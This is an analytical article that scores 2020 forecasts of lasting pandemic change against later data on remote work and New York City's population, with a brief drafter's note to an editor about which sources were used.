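# How well did 2020 predictions of a permanently changed world hold up?

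## What people predicted in 2020 and how to score it

COVID-19 spread around the world in the first months of 2020. By late March many governments had closed schools, shops and borders, and much of the world's office staff was working from home. Alongside the forecasts of infections and deaths, academics, executives and journalists predicted how people would live afterwards. They wrote that people would keep working from home, move out of big cities, fly less, shop online and see their doctors by video, and that much of this would be permanent.

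One large group of these forecasters wrote specifically about 2025. That year is over, and statistics now exist for most of the things they had in mind. Their predictions are still not simple to check, partly because of how they phrased them and partly because measuring a change requires first choosing what to compare it with.

### Where the predictions come from

Three collections from 2020 give a fair idea of the mood. The earliest is Politico's *Coronavirus will change the world permanently. Here's how*, from March. The editors "surveyed more than 30 smart, macro thinkers" within a week. Although the headline used "will," they wrote in the text that the crisis "could be bigger" than the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

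Also in March, the magazine Foreign Policy published *How the World Will Look After the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Mahbubani, Walt, Niblett and others, 2020), a set of short essays by twelve scholars and think-tank figures. The editors wrote in the introduction that the pandemic "will change the world forever," but several of the essays are more careful. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that he was not fond of the word "permanent" and expected most governments to turn inward "at least for a few years." Kishore Mahbubani, of the National University of Singapore, thought the pandemic would not fundamentally change the direction of the world economy, only speed up a shift toward China that had already begun. In April, Foreign Policy published a similar set by nine contributors, *How the Economy Will Look After the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Stiglitz, Shiller and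 colleagues, 2020), and the editors again wrote "forever."

The largest collection of predictions came from the Pew Research Center and Elon University. According to Pew Research Center's *Experts Say the ‘New Normal’ in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven* (2021), the two invited more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer an online questionnaire between June 30 and July 27, 2020, and 915 people answered at least one question. Of these, 47 percent expected life in 2025 to be mostly worse for most people than before the pandemic, 39 percent expected it to be mostly better, and 14 percent expected little difference from how things would have turned out with no pandemic.

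None of these is a random sample. Editors at the two magazines picked people whose views they wanted to print. Pew and Elon drew their list largely from technology, policy and research circles, and the people on it chose whether to respond. Pew calls the exercise nonscientific and warns that the results do not represent any wider population, so the 47 percent describes only the people who responded.

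A proper survey from the same summer gives a different picture. In August 2020, Pew Research Center asked 13,200 US adults what they expected once the pandemic was over (*About half of Americans say their lives will remain changed*, 2020). Of these, 51 percent expected their lives to "remain changed in major ways" and 48 percent expected to go basically back to normal, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The two questions differ too much for anyone to subtract one result from the other, but a reader who knew only the magazine headlines would not have guessed that nearly half the country expected normal life to return.

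A few of the invited experts also expected old habits to return. Greg Sherwin, an engineering executive at Singularity University, a Californian education company, told Pew Research Center that people would realize "before 2021" that they had overestimated the change, and would stop saying offices would never be the same. He compared this to 1919, when he said everyone quickly went back to their usual social habits. His date, at least, was too early, since Americans were still wearing masks on domestic flights in early 2022.

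### Forecasts, possibilities and hopes

Much of what these people wrote has no score, and never will. The reason is grammatical as often as it is factual.

A prediction can be scored if it names a quantity, a direction or size of change, and a date. Philip Neches, a technology investor and mentor, told Pew Research Center that "business travel will not recover to pre-pandemic levels." Pew's question was about 2025, so we can test his forecast by comparing statistics on business travel that year with the level before the pandemic. In the same canvassing, Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at UCLA, went further and wrote that within five years more people would order goods online for delivery than go to stores to shop.

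Robin Niblett, then head of the London think tank Chatham House, wrote in the collection by Mahbubani and colleagues that the pandemic "could be the straw that breaks the camel's back of economic globalization." Because he wrote "could," his claim would count as right if globalization collapsed but not as wrong if it survived. Such a claim can be scored if the forecaster attaches a probability to it. A single claim with a probability is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but with a few dozen a reader can check calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches results. If someone is well calibrated, about 75 percent of the claims they held with 75 percent confidence should come true. Hardly anyone in the three collections gave a probability.

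Other statements express hopes. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser to India's prime minister, wrote for Foreign Policy that if the pandemic shocked countries into cooperating, "it will have served a useful purpose." Mike Godwin, a lawyer who once worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, said the improvement he most hoped for was cheap and reliable broadband. These statements describe what the writers wanted, so it would not be fair to score them right or wrong by whether it happened.

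Predictions that use the word "will" can also be hard to score. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, predicted a world "less open, less prosperous, and less free," but gave no baseline or date for "less prosperous." World output fell in 2020 and then grew again, so whether he was right about prosperity depends on the year a reader picks. It is hard to imagine a future that would disprove the prediction of John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, who wrote that some people would see the crisis as a triumph for democracy and others as proof of the benefits of authoritarian rule.

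Scientists' predictions were not much easier to score. University of Waterloo's *Forecasting a post-pandemic world* describes the World After COVID project, in which the psychologist Igor Grossmann asked 57 behavioral, political and social scientists, nominated by an advisory board, five standard questions. Their answers covered more than 60 themes. Close to half of the scientists said that the same consequence could be both good and bad, which may well be true but can't be checked against what happened.

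By contrast, a forecast of U.S. case counts from that spring can be fully scored. On March 16 and 17, 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 18 virologists and epidemiologists how many confirmed cases the United States would have by March 29. The average guess was 20,000 and the real number was 122,653, according to UnHerd, a British online magazine. Only three of the 18 gave a worst case that high. The experts did badly, but to their credit, their forecasts were specific enough to check.

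### Direction, size and permanence

A prediction can be partly right, so it makes sense to judge separately whether the quantity moved in the predicted direction, whether it moved about as far as predicted, and whether it stayed there.

Directional accuracy, the share of predictions that got the direction of change right regardless of its size, is the easiest test and the easiest to pass by luck. Guessing gives about 50 percent, and predicting "up" for something that had risen every year for a decade is very likely to be right. Anyone could have said in 2019 that more people would shop online in 2025, without knowing about the virus. A forecaster therefore has to beat a baseline forecast, a simple rule that needs no insight. The two baselines that matter here are "no change," meaning that things go back to where they were in 2019, and "the old trend continues."

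Size needs a number, or at least a word that a reader can turn into one. "Sharply" will do, roughly. "Different" won't.

Permanence is the hardest part to score. Most of the bold claims of 2020 described a discontinuous change, meaning a jump well off the earlier trend that does not reverse, rather than a steady change or a temporary spike. No one can confirm in 2026 that a change is permanent. Data can show at most that it was still there five or six years later, after the emergency had ended and people were free to return to their old habits.

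### How much of the jump remained

A simple measure of permanence is the lasting share, the part of the 2020 jump that was still there later:

lasting share = (later level − 2019 level) ÷ (2020 peak − 2019 level)

In a hypothetical gym, 10 percent of members took classes by video in 2019, 50 percent did in 2020, and 20 percent did in 2025. The increase in 2020 was 40 points and 10 of them remained in 2025, so the lasting share is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. Someone who predicted in 2020 that video classes were here to stay was right about the direction, but a prediction that half of all members would keep taking them was far too high.

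The formula works well if the quantity was flat before 2019, but it is misleading if the quantity was already growing. For example, a shop might have 100 online orders a week in 2019, with that number rising by 10 each year. If orders jump to 180 in 2020 and settle at 160 by 2025, the lasting share is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent, which looks like a large permanent change. But the old growth would have brought the shop to 160 by 2025 anyway, so the pandemic only made some of that growth happen sooner.

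| Online orders per week (invented) | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 100 | 180 | 160 |
| Old trend, 10 more orders each year | 100 | 110 | 160 |
| Old trend, 10 percent more each year | 100 | 110 | 177 |

If the shop keeps adding 10 orders a year, it will reach 190 in 2028, and the lasting share will be over 100 percent. For something already declining before 2019, the mistake is in the opposite direction, and a reader would blame the pandemic for losses that would have happened anyway.

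The comparison with 2019 therefore needs a second one, with the pre-pandemic trend, meaning where the quantity would be today if its growth up to 2019 had continued. This comparison is less solid than it looks, because someone has to choose the shape of the trend. In the last row of the table, the trend for the shop's orders grows by 10 percent a year instead of by 10 orders. The two trends are identical in 2020, but by 2025 the percentage trend reaches 177, which puts the shop 17 orders below trend instead of back on it. When the choice of trend changes the verdict, the verdict should be that the evidence is unclear.

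The Pew and Elon question mixed up the two comparisons. Respondents who chose "worse" or "better" were comparing 2025 with life before the pandemic. Those who chose "not much different" were comparing it with a 2025 without the pandemic. Someone who thought life had been getting worse for years, and would keep getting worse at the same pace, could have chosen either "worse" or "not much different" and been consistent.

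### Which predictions to score

The choice of predictions also affects the score. People mostly remember the spectacular failures, because a wrong claim about the death of the handshake makes a better story than a correct one about something dull. Anyone who compiles a list in 2025 of what experts said in 2020 already knows how the predictions turned out, and will tend to pick the embarrassing ones, or the flattering ones if the compiler is the expert. Collections that editors and researchers closed in 2020 are fairer evidence because nobody could choose the entries by how they turned out, though they are biased toward people with something striking to say.

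One way around the problem is to grade every prediction. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers prediction threads on all kinds of subjects since 2008 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. As of November 29, 2026, it held 14,035 measurable forecasts, of which 5,807 had come due and been graded. About 41 percent of those came true cleanly.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can mislead, even with a full archive. Of the archive's 4,045 forecasts that run to 2029, 162 have come true, 7 have failed and 3,876 are still open. The high ratio of successes to failures isn't a sign of remarkable foresight, because a claim that something will happen by 2029 can come true early but can rarely fail before the deadline. Claims that a change is permanent have the opposite problem, since they can fail at any time but can never be finally confirmed.

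The other way is for forecasters to record their predictions and later score them themselves. In May 2020 an author at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a Michigan research institute that promotes free markets, wrote down 25 predictions about the pandemic, each required to be specific and unhedged, and sent them to colleagues. In The Detroit News (2025), the author reported that just over half were right, many were wrong and a handful were unclear.

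Health Business Group's *Five pandemic predictions five months later. Was I right?* (2020) reviews in September the forecasts its author made in April. It acknowledges that they had no time frame and concludes, "overall I think I did well." That may be true, but a forecaster who sets no deadline can choose when to score the predictions.

The Mackinac author's own marking is strict, sometimes stricter than necessary. One prediction was that there would be "dozens" of fraudulent claims for government pandemic aid. The author counted it as wrong because the Labor Department says 2,000 people faced charges over unemployment insurance alone. Fraud did occur, but on a far larger scale than predicted. The author also marked as wrong a prediction that union membership rates would be "relatively unaffected," because the rate rose to 10.8 percent of workers in 2020 and then fell to a record low of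 9.9 percent by 2024. But the rate had been falling for decades, so a lower rate in 2024 is roughly what "unaffected" would look like, and the prediction could arguably count as right.

A prediction of a record spike in gun purchases was right. Americans bought 21.8 million guns in 2020. Sales have since fallen but remain above their earlier level, although the author predicted only a spike.

The author candidly calls the overall result a little better than a coin flip, but that isn't quite the right benchmark because the 25 predictions were not equally hard. One was that a major film about COVID-19 would star Steve Carell, Tom Hanks, Brad Pitt or Julia Roberts, which was very unlikely. Another was that at least one college in Michigan would close for good, with no deadline, and Finlandia University closed in 2023. Scoring the list also leaves out what was never on it, such as vaccine mandates,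 learning losses and the length of the lockdowns, which the author admits to not having foreseen.

<!-- Note to editor: the research notes say the tool refused Politico's article and said not to look for it elsewhere, and that you were still to confirm whether the reprints (S7, S8) may be used. I found no confirmation, so I left both out. Politico appears only through the citation record (S16), and the example entries you asked for come from Foreign Policy and Pew/Elon instead. -->

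## Remote work

Forecasts about remote work are relatively easy to check because some forecasters gave numbers in 2020, and three of them have regularly surveyed American workers ever since. They track the work-from-home rate, the percentage of full paid workdays worked at home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, put the U.S. rate at 7.2 percent in 2019 and 61.5 percent in May 2020. Forecasters in 2020 were in effect guessing where between those two numbers the rate would settle.

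### What firms and workers expected

In May 2020 the Atlanta Fed, one of the U.S. central bank's regional banks, added two questions to its regular survey of senior managers. It asked what percentage of their full-time employees had worked from home in 2019 and what percentage would do so after the pandemic. The managers sorted their staff into four groups, from those at home five days a week to those rarely or never at home. From the answers, the bank's economists calculated that employees worked 5.5 percent of days at home in 2019 and would work 16.6 percent at home after the pandemic. The 2019 figure closely matched a government time-use survey, which suggests that the managers knew what their staff had been doing.

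The Atlanta economists compared this forecast with an upper limit on remote work. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified all U.S. occupations by whether people could do them entirely at home, and found that 37 percent of jobs, accounting for 46 percent of wages, qualified. It excluded only jobs that clearly could not be done at home and ignored much that would merely make working there difficult. For example, it counted 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, according to ProMarket's *How many jobs can be done at home in the United States*. "Can does not mean will," the Atlanta economists wrote. The managers behind the forecast expected nearly 30 percent of full-time staff to work from home at least one day a week, well under the upper limit.

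When the bank repeated the exercise in January 2021, the forecast had fallen to 14.6 percent of workdays, Altig, Barrero and colleagues reported in *WFH Is Onstage and Here to Stay*. The managers still expected about as many people to work at home at least once a week, but they now expected 6 percent to be fully remote, down from 10 percent.

Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who worked on the Atlanta surveys, also surveyed workers online. They covered U.S. residents aged 20 to 64 who had earned at least $20,000 in 2019, and reweighted the answers to match the workforce by earnings, industry and state. They asked how often each person's employer was planning for them to work full days at home "After COVID, in 2022 and later." Answers ranged from "never" to five or more days a week, and the economists counted each day as 20 percent of the working week. If an employer had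 announced no policy, they counted zero, which they considered the cautious choice. In October 2020, *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis 2020) used 12,500 responses to forecast that people would work 20 percent of full workdays at home after the pandemic. A longer paper with the same title (Barrero, Bloom and Davis 2021) used the 22,500 responses collected by January and raised the forecast to 22 percent.

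The same survey asked workers how often they would like to work at home, and the average answer was 46.5 percent of days. The economists based their forecast on employers' plans instead, because employers would have the final say. A forecast based on workers' preferences would have been far too high.

### What executives predicted

Forecasts by executives from the same months are harder to score. In May 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, predicted that within five to ten years "we could have ~50% working remote," according to Axios' *Facebook could have 50% of staff on remote work by 2030*. He called this a prediction rather than a target, "based on the demand we've seen so far." The forecast covers only his own company and runs to 2030. It isn't clear whether someone who comes in three days a week counts as "working remote." If so, he may well be right, because employees in the information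 industry averaged about 2.6 days a week at home in 2023. But the company has required most office-based staff to come in three days a week since September 2023, so he looks wrong if he meant fully remote.

In 2020 Twitter, then run by Jack Dorsey, promised employees who could do their jobs from home and wanted to continue "forever" that "we will make that happen," as quoted in Fortune's *Twitter CEO gives employees the choice to work from wherever they want* (2020). Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and ended the policy the next month, two and a half years after the promise.

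The broader claim that the office was finished usually came without a number or a date. Axios linked its Zuckerberg story to another headlined "Many tech workers won't go back to offices after coronavirus crisis," and whether that came true depends on how many workers count as "many." Other chief executives were divided at the time. Reed Hastings of Netflix called working apart "a pure negative," while Heyward Donigan of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid said her company had adapted "unbelievably well." Tim Cook of Apple admitted that working apart was no match for being in the same room, but he expected some of the new habits to stay because they worked well. Cook's prediction, though the vaguest, has held up best.

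In November 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated how much U.S. employees could work remotely. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *What's next for remote work*, 22 percent could work remotely three to five days a week without losing productivity, 17 percent could do so one to three days, and 61 percent could manage a few hours a week at most. McKinsey's analysts rated more than 2,000 work activities for whether someone had to be physically present. In a version that the World Economic Forum (2020) published in December, they wrote that they had done this "rather than trying to predict how sticky remote work will be." The 22 percent therefore can't be scored as a prediction, but it is useful as an upper limit. Taking the middle of each range, the three groups together could spend roughly 24 percent of workdays at home.

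At a New York Times conference in November 2020, Bill Gates predicted that "over 30% of days in the office will go away," along with half of business travel, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is the effect COVID-19 will have on business travel* (2020). He did not say when this would happen. He also expected the effect to vary by company, according to PYMNTS's *WFH, COVID Have Changed Business Travel, Bill Gates Says*.

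### Where the rate settled

Americans worked about 26 percent of paid days at home in July 2026, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The data come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which also produced the forecasts. Among full-time employees over the previous year, 62 percent worked entirely on site, 26 percent split the week, and 12 percent were fully remote. Most full-time employees (88 percent) therefore still go to a workplace at least some of the time, but work patterns have not returned to those of 2019.

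The share of days worked from home fell quickly until about 2022 and has moved little since. It was 28 percent in June 2023. Monthly figures are noisy. In the series in *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), the share fell from 27.3 percent in December 2025 to 24.5 percent in January, then returned to 26.9 percent in March. The share has also been less stable for graduates. People with a four-year degree worked 34.8 percent of days at home in 2023 and 30.8 percent in the first part of 2026, while the share for people with no education beyond high school fell only from 20.1 to 19.1 percent.

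About 35 percent of the 2020 jump in remote work has lasted, calculated as (26 − 7.2) ÷ (61.5 − 7.2), so someone who took the spring of 2020 as the new normal would have been badly wrong. But the current rate is still far above the old trend. The rate rose from 0.4 percent in 1965 to 7.2 percent in 2019. It would be about 8 percent in 2026 if it had kept adding the same number of points a year, or about 10.5 percent if it had kept growing by the same percentage. Compared with either trend, the change has been discontinuous, at least so far.

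The survey forecasts did well by this standard, though all of them were too low. Measured against 26 percent, the October 2020 forecast missed by six points and the January 2021 forecast by four, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by nearly 19. Part of the shortfall probably comes from counting undecided employers as zero. The Atlanta panel's May 2020 forecast of 16.6 percent can't fairly be compared with the 26 percent because the two surveys cover different people. In November 2024 the bank's own panel reported that 20 percent of workdays were worked from home, so the May 2020 forecast was only about three and a half points too low. The January 2021 update was further off, despite eight more months of experience.

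If people worked 7.2 percent of days at home in 2019, they worked 92.8 percent elsewhere. That share is now 74 percent, a fall of about 20 percent. Gates forecast a fall of "over 30 percent," which would require a work-from-home rate above 35 percent. He was right about the direction but overestimated the size by half.

Gates said "office," but the survey's workdays also include days in shops, hospitals and factories. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) compares the survey with two sources that track office buildings. Kastle, a security company, counts card swipes at office entrances, which in December 2024 were 45 percent below their early February 2020 level. Placer.ai, which uses cell-phone locations, put visits to office buildings in October 2024 at 28 percent below January 2020. Gates's 30 percent lies between the two. Neither source measures home working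 alone, since office attendance also falls when a company closes an office or lays people off. His forecast was about right if he meant only office work and too high if he meant all workdays, but he never said which he meant.

### How reliable the numbers are

All of this depends on the survey, which critics have argued exaggerates the change. The main critique, *Working from Home Has Increased More Modestly Than Many Believe* (2023), came from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets. It argued that the economists had combined two different data sources. The figures before the pandemic came from large government surveys and those after it from a new online panel, so part of the jump could reflect the switch.

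The analysts therefore looked for surveys that ran both before and after 2020. The best was the American Time Use Survey, in which people keep a diary of one whole day. The share of full workdays spent at home in these diaries slightly more than tripled, from 6.7 percent in 2019 to 21.7 percent in 2022, while the economists' published series rose to more than six times its earlier level. AEI also pointed out that the online survey had changed its questions twice. The measured rate jumped 8.4 percentage points at the first change, in November 2020, and fell 8.6 points at the second, a year later. The economists use a statistical adjustment to smooth these breaks, but AEI doubted that anyone could know how well it worked for the earliest months.

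In February 2025 the economists, with Shelby Buckman of Stanford, published their own comparison of nine sources. Headline rates of remote work for 2023 and 2024 ranged from about 15 percent to more than 35 percent, and they found that much of the spread came from differences in what the surveys asked. The American Community Survey, for example, asks people how they usually got to work last week and tells them to choose the method that covered most of the distance. Someone who works at home four days and drives in on the fifth should answer "driving." The survey therefore counts fully remote workers but misses nearly everyone who works from home only part of the week.

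The Current Population Survey's question about remote work began with a reference to the pandemic, so people who worked at home for other reasons may have said no. To test this, the economists gave a quarter of their October 2023 respondents the government's wording and another quarter a revised version. The revision left out the pandemic, asked about work "for your job" instead of work "for pay," and included places like coffee shops. It raised the measured share of hours worked remotely by three percentage points, or about 15 percent.

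After Buckman and colleagues matched ages, earnings and periods as well as they could, the rates of working from home for 2023 still ran from 19.8 percent in the time-use diaries to 29.1 percent in a Census Bureau online survey. They settled on about a quarter. That answers the objection to the level better than the objection to the increase, because the diaries are the only one of these sources that measured full workdays at home in the same way before and after the pandemic, and they show a smaller rise. AEI's prediction of about 19 percent in the diaries for 2023 was also nearly right. Buckman and colleagues found that almost half of the gap between the diaries and their own survey arises because the diary sample leaves out the self-employed, who work at home more.

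In *Measuring Trends in Work from Home*, written for the St. Louis Fed, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) compared six U.S. datasets. All six showed that working from home was substantially more common in 2024 than before the pandemic. The researchers also checked people's answers about commuting against phone location data.

The choice of baseline also matters, and the economists have changed theirs. In January 2021 they calculated a pre-pandemic rate of 5.3 percent from government tabulations for 2017 and 2018. The calculation, given in a footnote, contains an error. In the tabulation, 12.8 percent of people who ever worked full days at home did so three or four days a week, but the formula uses 17.4 percent. Correcting this gives 4.8 percent, the figure they later published. In February 2026 the group's website, WFH Research (2026), still used a baseline from 2017–18. By May it had switched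 to the 2019 diaries, which give about 7 percent.

| How to measure the change | Before | After | Times higher | Fall in days worked outside the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey, 2017–18 baseline | 4.8% | 26% (2026) | 5.4 | 22% |
| Online survey, 2019 baseline | 7.2% | 26% (2026) | 3.6 | 20% |
| Time-use diaries only | 6.7% | 21.7% (2022) | 3.2 | 16% |

Most of the difference between "five times higher" and "three times higher" comes from dividing by a small number. The verdict on Gates is nearly the same in every row. The lasting share also hardly depends on the baseline, at 37 percent with the old one and 35 percent with the new one. It is more sensitive to the peak, which came from the survey's first and crudest question. If the true peak was 50 percent instead of 61.5, the lasting share would be about 44 percent. The diaries have no figure for 2020, so they can't be used to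 check the peak.

The 22 percent forecast was close by either measure. It was four points too low according to the online survey and about two points too high according to the 2023 diaries.

### Why home working lasted

In the January 2021 paper, Barrero and colleagues gave five reasons why working from home would outlast the pandemic. These reasons should be checked separately from the forecast, which could be right even if they are wrong.

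Their most developed explanation for why remote work would last was forced experimentation. Before 2020 a firm knew roughly how well its staff worked in the office, but not how well they would work at home, and finding out was costly and risky. The pandemic made every firm try home working at the same time. Even if firms had been right about it on average, those that did better than expected would keep some of it. If firms had been too pessimistic on average, still more would. The survey suggested that expectations had been too pessimistic, since 61.5 percent of people who had worked at home said it had gone better than expected and only 13.2 percent said worse.

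Later evidence fits this. Barrero and colleagues (2023) reported that workers in a sample of 27 countries also found themselves more productive at home, on average, than they had expected, and that employers planned more home working for those who had been more pleasantly surprised. Home working also lasted more in countries and regions with longer and stricter lockdowns, where people had more time to try it. However, this evidence is weakened by workers rating their own productivity, and employers are less enthusiastic. *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7 percent of firms said on-site work was more productive and 2 percent said home working was.

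A second reason was investment. The average home worker had spent about 14 hours and $600 on setting up, and employers paid 62 percent of the money. Counting people's time, this came to about 1.3 percent of GDP. The investment must have helped in 2021 and 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for 2026, because many of the laptops will have needed replacing by then, and employers who replace them are choosing home working again.

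The economists also expected fear of infection to keep people away from offices. In late 2020, only 27 percent of respondents said they would return fully to their old activities once a vaccine was widely available. This reason has held up worst. Weekly COVID deaths in the United States fell from a peak of 70 per million people in January 2021 to under 10 after March 2022, and the work-from-home rate then leveled off instead of continuing down. Fear still matters for some people. Buckman and colleagues found that those who live with or care for someone especially vulnerable to infection work from home at a rate about six percentage points higher than otherwise similar workers.

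The remaining explanations are reduced stigma and new technology. Two-thirds of respondents said that people they knew thought better of home working than before, and the share of new patents mentioning home working more than doubled by June 2020. Both probably helped, but the evidence dates from 2020, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the other factors.

The later data also show that workers like remote work, which the authors treated as a consequence of the shift rather than a cause. Respondents valued the option of two or three days a week at home at about 8 percent of their pay, so an employer who takes it away is in effect cutting wages. Some have done so anyway, since managers decide how much of the feasible remote work to allow. In 2022, 45 percent of Honda's U.S. job postings for engineers offered some remote work and none of Tesla's did, although the jobs are much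 the same. *Heterogeneity in Work from Home* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across industries. How many of an industry's jobs people could do at home predicted actual home working well during the first year or two of the pandemic, but much less well before and afterwards.

### Return-to-office orders

Since 2022 many managers have decided to reduce remote work. According to McKinsey Global Institute, JPMorgan Chase had plans in late 2020 for employees to work at home two days a week or one to two weeks a month. In early 2025 the bank ordered its hybrid staff back five days a week, and that same winter President Trump ordered federal agencies to bring their employees back full-time. News like this could reasonably have led people to expect the work-from-home rate to collapse.

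The national rate of remote work didn't fall partly because the large firms whose return-to-office orders make the news employ a small share of workers. Firms with more than 5,000 employees employed only about 15 percent of full-time workers in the economists' 2023 sample, and nearly two-thirds of those were already on site every day. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so if an order ended two days a week at home for a million of them, the national rate would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, far less than it moves by chance from month to month.

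Many employers also don't enforce their rules. In the 2025 study, 70 percent of firms did not monitor whether employees met on-site requirements, and 75 percent did not track how much people worked at home. Most firms are small, however, so these figures are weak evidence of how strictly the big banks and technology companies enforce their rules. Workers may resist too. Among those on hybrid schedules, 49 percent said they would comply with a full-time office order, up from 46 percent in late 2024, according to Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site. The others said they would look for another job or quit. People often threaten to quit and then stay, so the true compliance rate is probably higher.

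Return-to-office orders have had some effect. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of full-time employees who work entirely on site rose from 59 to 62 percent and the hybrid share fell from 29 to 26 percent, while the fully remote share stayed at 12 percent. The decline in remote work among graduates also suggests an effect, since they hold most of the jobs that such orders cover. But since mid-2022, employers have consistently planned for between 1.3 and 1.5 days a week at home in the coming year, and their earlier plans were a good guide to what happened.

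## Cities and offices

Many people who expected remote work to last also expected it to shrink big cities. They saw little reason for someone who could do a Manhattan job from Phoenix to pay Manhattan rent. James Altucher, a writer and co-owner of a New York comedy club, made the best-known version of this argument in August 2020, after he had moved to Florida.

### The case that New York was finished

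In *NYC Is Dead Forever… Here's Why*, Altucher argued that New York was losing business, culture and food, the three main reasons he gave for moving there, all at once. He expected Midtown to stay empty because, he said, companies had learned that their staff worked even better from home. He estimated that 500 people had returned to the Time-Life Building, which had room for 8,000. Broadway and the museums had no firm reopening date, and he doubted that performers and investors would wait a year. He argued that every restaurant closure would hurt the places still open, because people pick a busy street before they pick a table. He guessed that more than 60 percent of the city's restaurants would close.

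Altucher argued that two feedback loops would then keep New York from recovering. Falling property prices would lead buyers to wait, which would push prices down further. The city, with a $9 billion deficit and fewer commuters, students and solvent landlords to tax, might have to raise taxes, which would give more people a reason to leave. New York had recovered from the September 11 attacks and the 2008 crash, but Altucher thought this time was different because average internet speeds had risen from 3 megabits per second in 2008, too slow for reliable video calls, to more than 20.

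Altucher's headline can't be tested because "forever" has no deadline, but most of the steps in his argument can be checked. One was already doubtful at the time. He wrote that rents and sale prices were down 30 to 50 percent, but a Newsday columnist checked his source and found that the number of Manhattan sales had fallen by 50 percent and prices by 17.7 percent.

### What others expected

The comedian Jerry Seinfeld replied in The New York Times that everyone hates doing things remotely and that energy comes from people who "coagulate together in crazy places like New York City," as Dan's Papers' *Jerry Seinfeld Rebuts LinkedIn User's Claim that NYC Is Dead for Good* (2020) reported. CBS News' *Jerry Seinfeld-James Altucher feud raises the question* noted that Seinfeld offered little data, but that economists have long found firms in the same industry do better close together. Altucher's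 point about restaurants relies on the same effect. Clustering can speed up decline as well as growth, so it could not settle the argument.

Altucher and the economist Jeffrey Sachs disagreed mainly about what would happen when prices fell. Altucher expected buyers to hold back, while Sachs, in *Jerry Seinfeld is right about New York's future*, predicted that rents and property prices would drop, owners would convert commercial space to other uses, and young people who could not afford the city before would move in. Sachs accepted much of Altucher's premise, and thought that many office workers would come in only one or two days a week and that thousands of shops would never reopen.

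Richard Florida, who studies cities at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that Seinfeld was "100% correct" about New York's resilience. He said about 100,000 New Yorkers, roughly 1 percent of the population, had filed a change of address at the height of the pandemic, and some had probably only gone to a second home. In November 2020, *Has COVID killed our cities?* (Pomeroy and Chainey, 2020) presented two more experts who expected cities to survive but thought they would have to adapt.

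Altucher did not back down in *Sorry Seinfeld*. He cited a record 13,117 vacant apartments and wrote that Citi, JPMorgan and Google were all leaving New York or going remote. JPMorgan has since ordered its staff back to the office.

### Who left and who arrived

New York had 8.80 million people at the April 2020 census. According to the NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City's Population Estimates and Trends* (2026), which uses Census Bureau estimates, the population fell to 8.36 million in July 2022 and recovered to 8.585 million by July 2025, regaining about half of the loss. The city is even further below its pre-pandemic trend. It grew by about 63,000 people a year between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, and at that pace it would have had about 9.1 million people by mid-2025.

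The table breaks down the change by source, in thousands of people. The rows do not add up exactly because the estimates leave a remainder.

| Year to July | Moves within the U.S. | Moves to and from abroad | Births minus deaths | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −330 | +20 | +30 | −303 |
| 2022 | −213 | +84 | +34 | −85 |
| 2023 | −121 | +155 | +36 | +71 |
| 2024 | −94 | +220 | +37 | +163 |
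| 2025 | −114 | +66 | +36 | −12 |

Altucher was right that people were leaving. In two years the city lost a net 542,000 residents to the rest of the country, far more than one would have expected from Florida's 1 percent. But the outflow then shrank to about its pre-pandemic size, which would not have happened in a death spiral.

Immigration accounts for the rebound. Between July 2022 and July 2024 the population grew by 234,000, while net immigration was 375,000. If immigration had been at the 2025 level, which the city's planners call comparable to before the pandemic, the population would have been roughly flat over those two years. This estimate probably overstates the effect a little, because other people would have rented some of the apartments that immigrants took. Neither Altucher nor Sachs mentioned immigration, and few forecasters in 2020 considered it. Sachs and Florida were right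 that the city would recover, but their arguments left out the source of much of its population recovery.

Manhattan is better evidence for Sachs. It lost 7 percent of its residents in the year to July 2021, more than any other borough. It then gained people from the rest of the country in each of the next two years, while the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens kept losing them. By July 2025 Manhattan was 1.7 percent below its 2020 census count, a smaller loss than any of those three boroughs had. This fits his prediction that lower prices would bring people back, although the reopening of offices, theaters and restaurants must have helped too.

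These estimates are also uncertain. The Census Bureau first put New York City's July 2024 population at 8.478 million and later raised it to 8.597 million, mostly because it had undercounted immigrants. That revision of 119,000 is more than half the remaining gap between the city's 2025 estimate and its 2020 census count.

Other large cities followed a similar path. Brookings' *Big city growth is slowing, reversing a post-pandemic resurgence* (2026) covers the 92 U.S. cities with more than 250,000 people. In the year to July 2021, 57 of them shrank. In 2023–24 the 92 cities grew by 1.13 percent as a group and only eight shrank, but in 2024–25 growth fell to 0.31 percent and 32 shrank. Brookings attributes the slowdown mainly to lower immigration. San Francisco, which lost 6.76 percent of its population in the first pandemic year, was one of the few to grow slightly faster in 2024–25 than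 the year before, partly because of the AI boom.

### Rents and jobs

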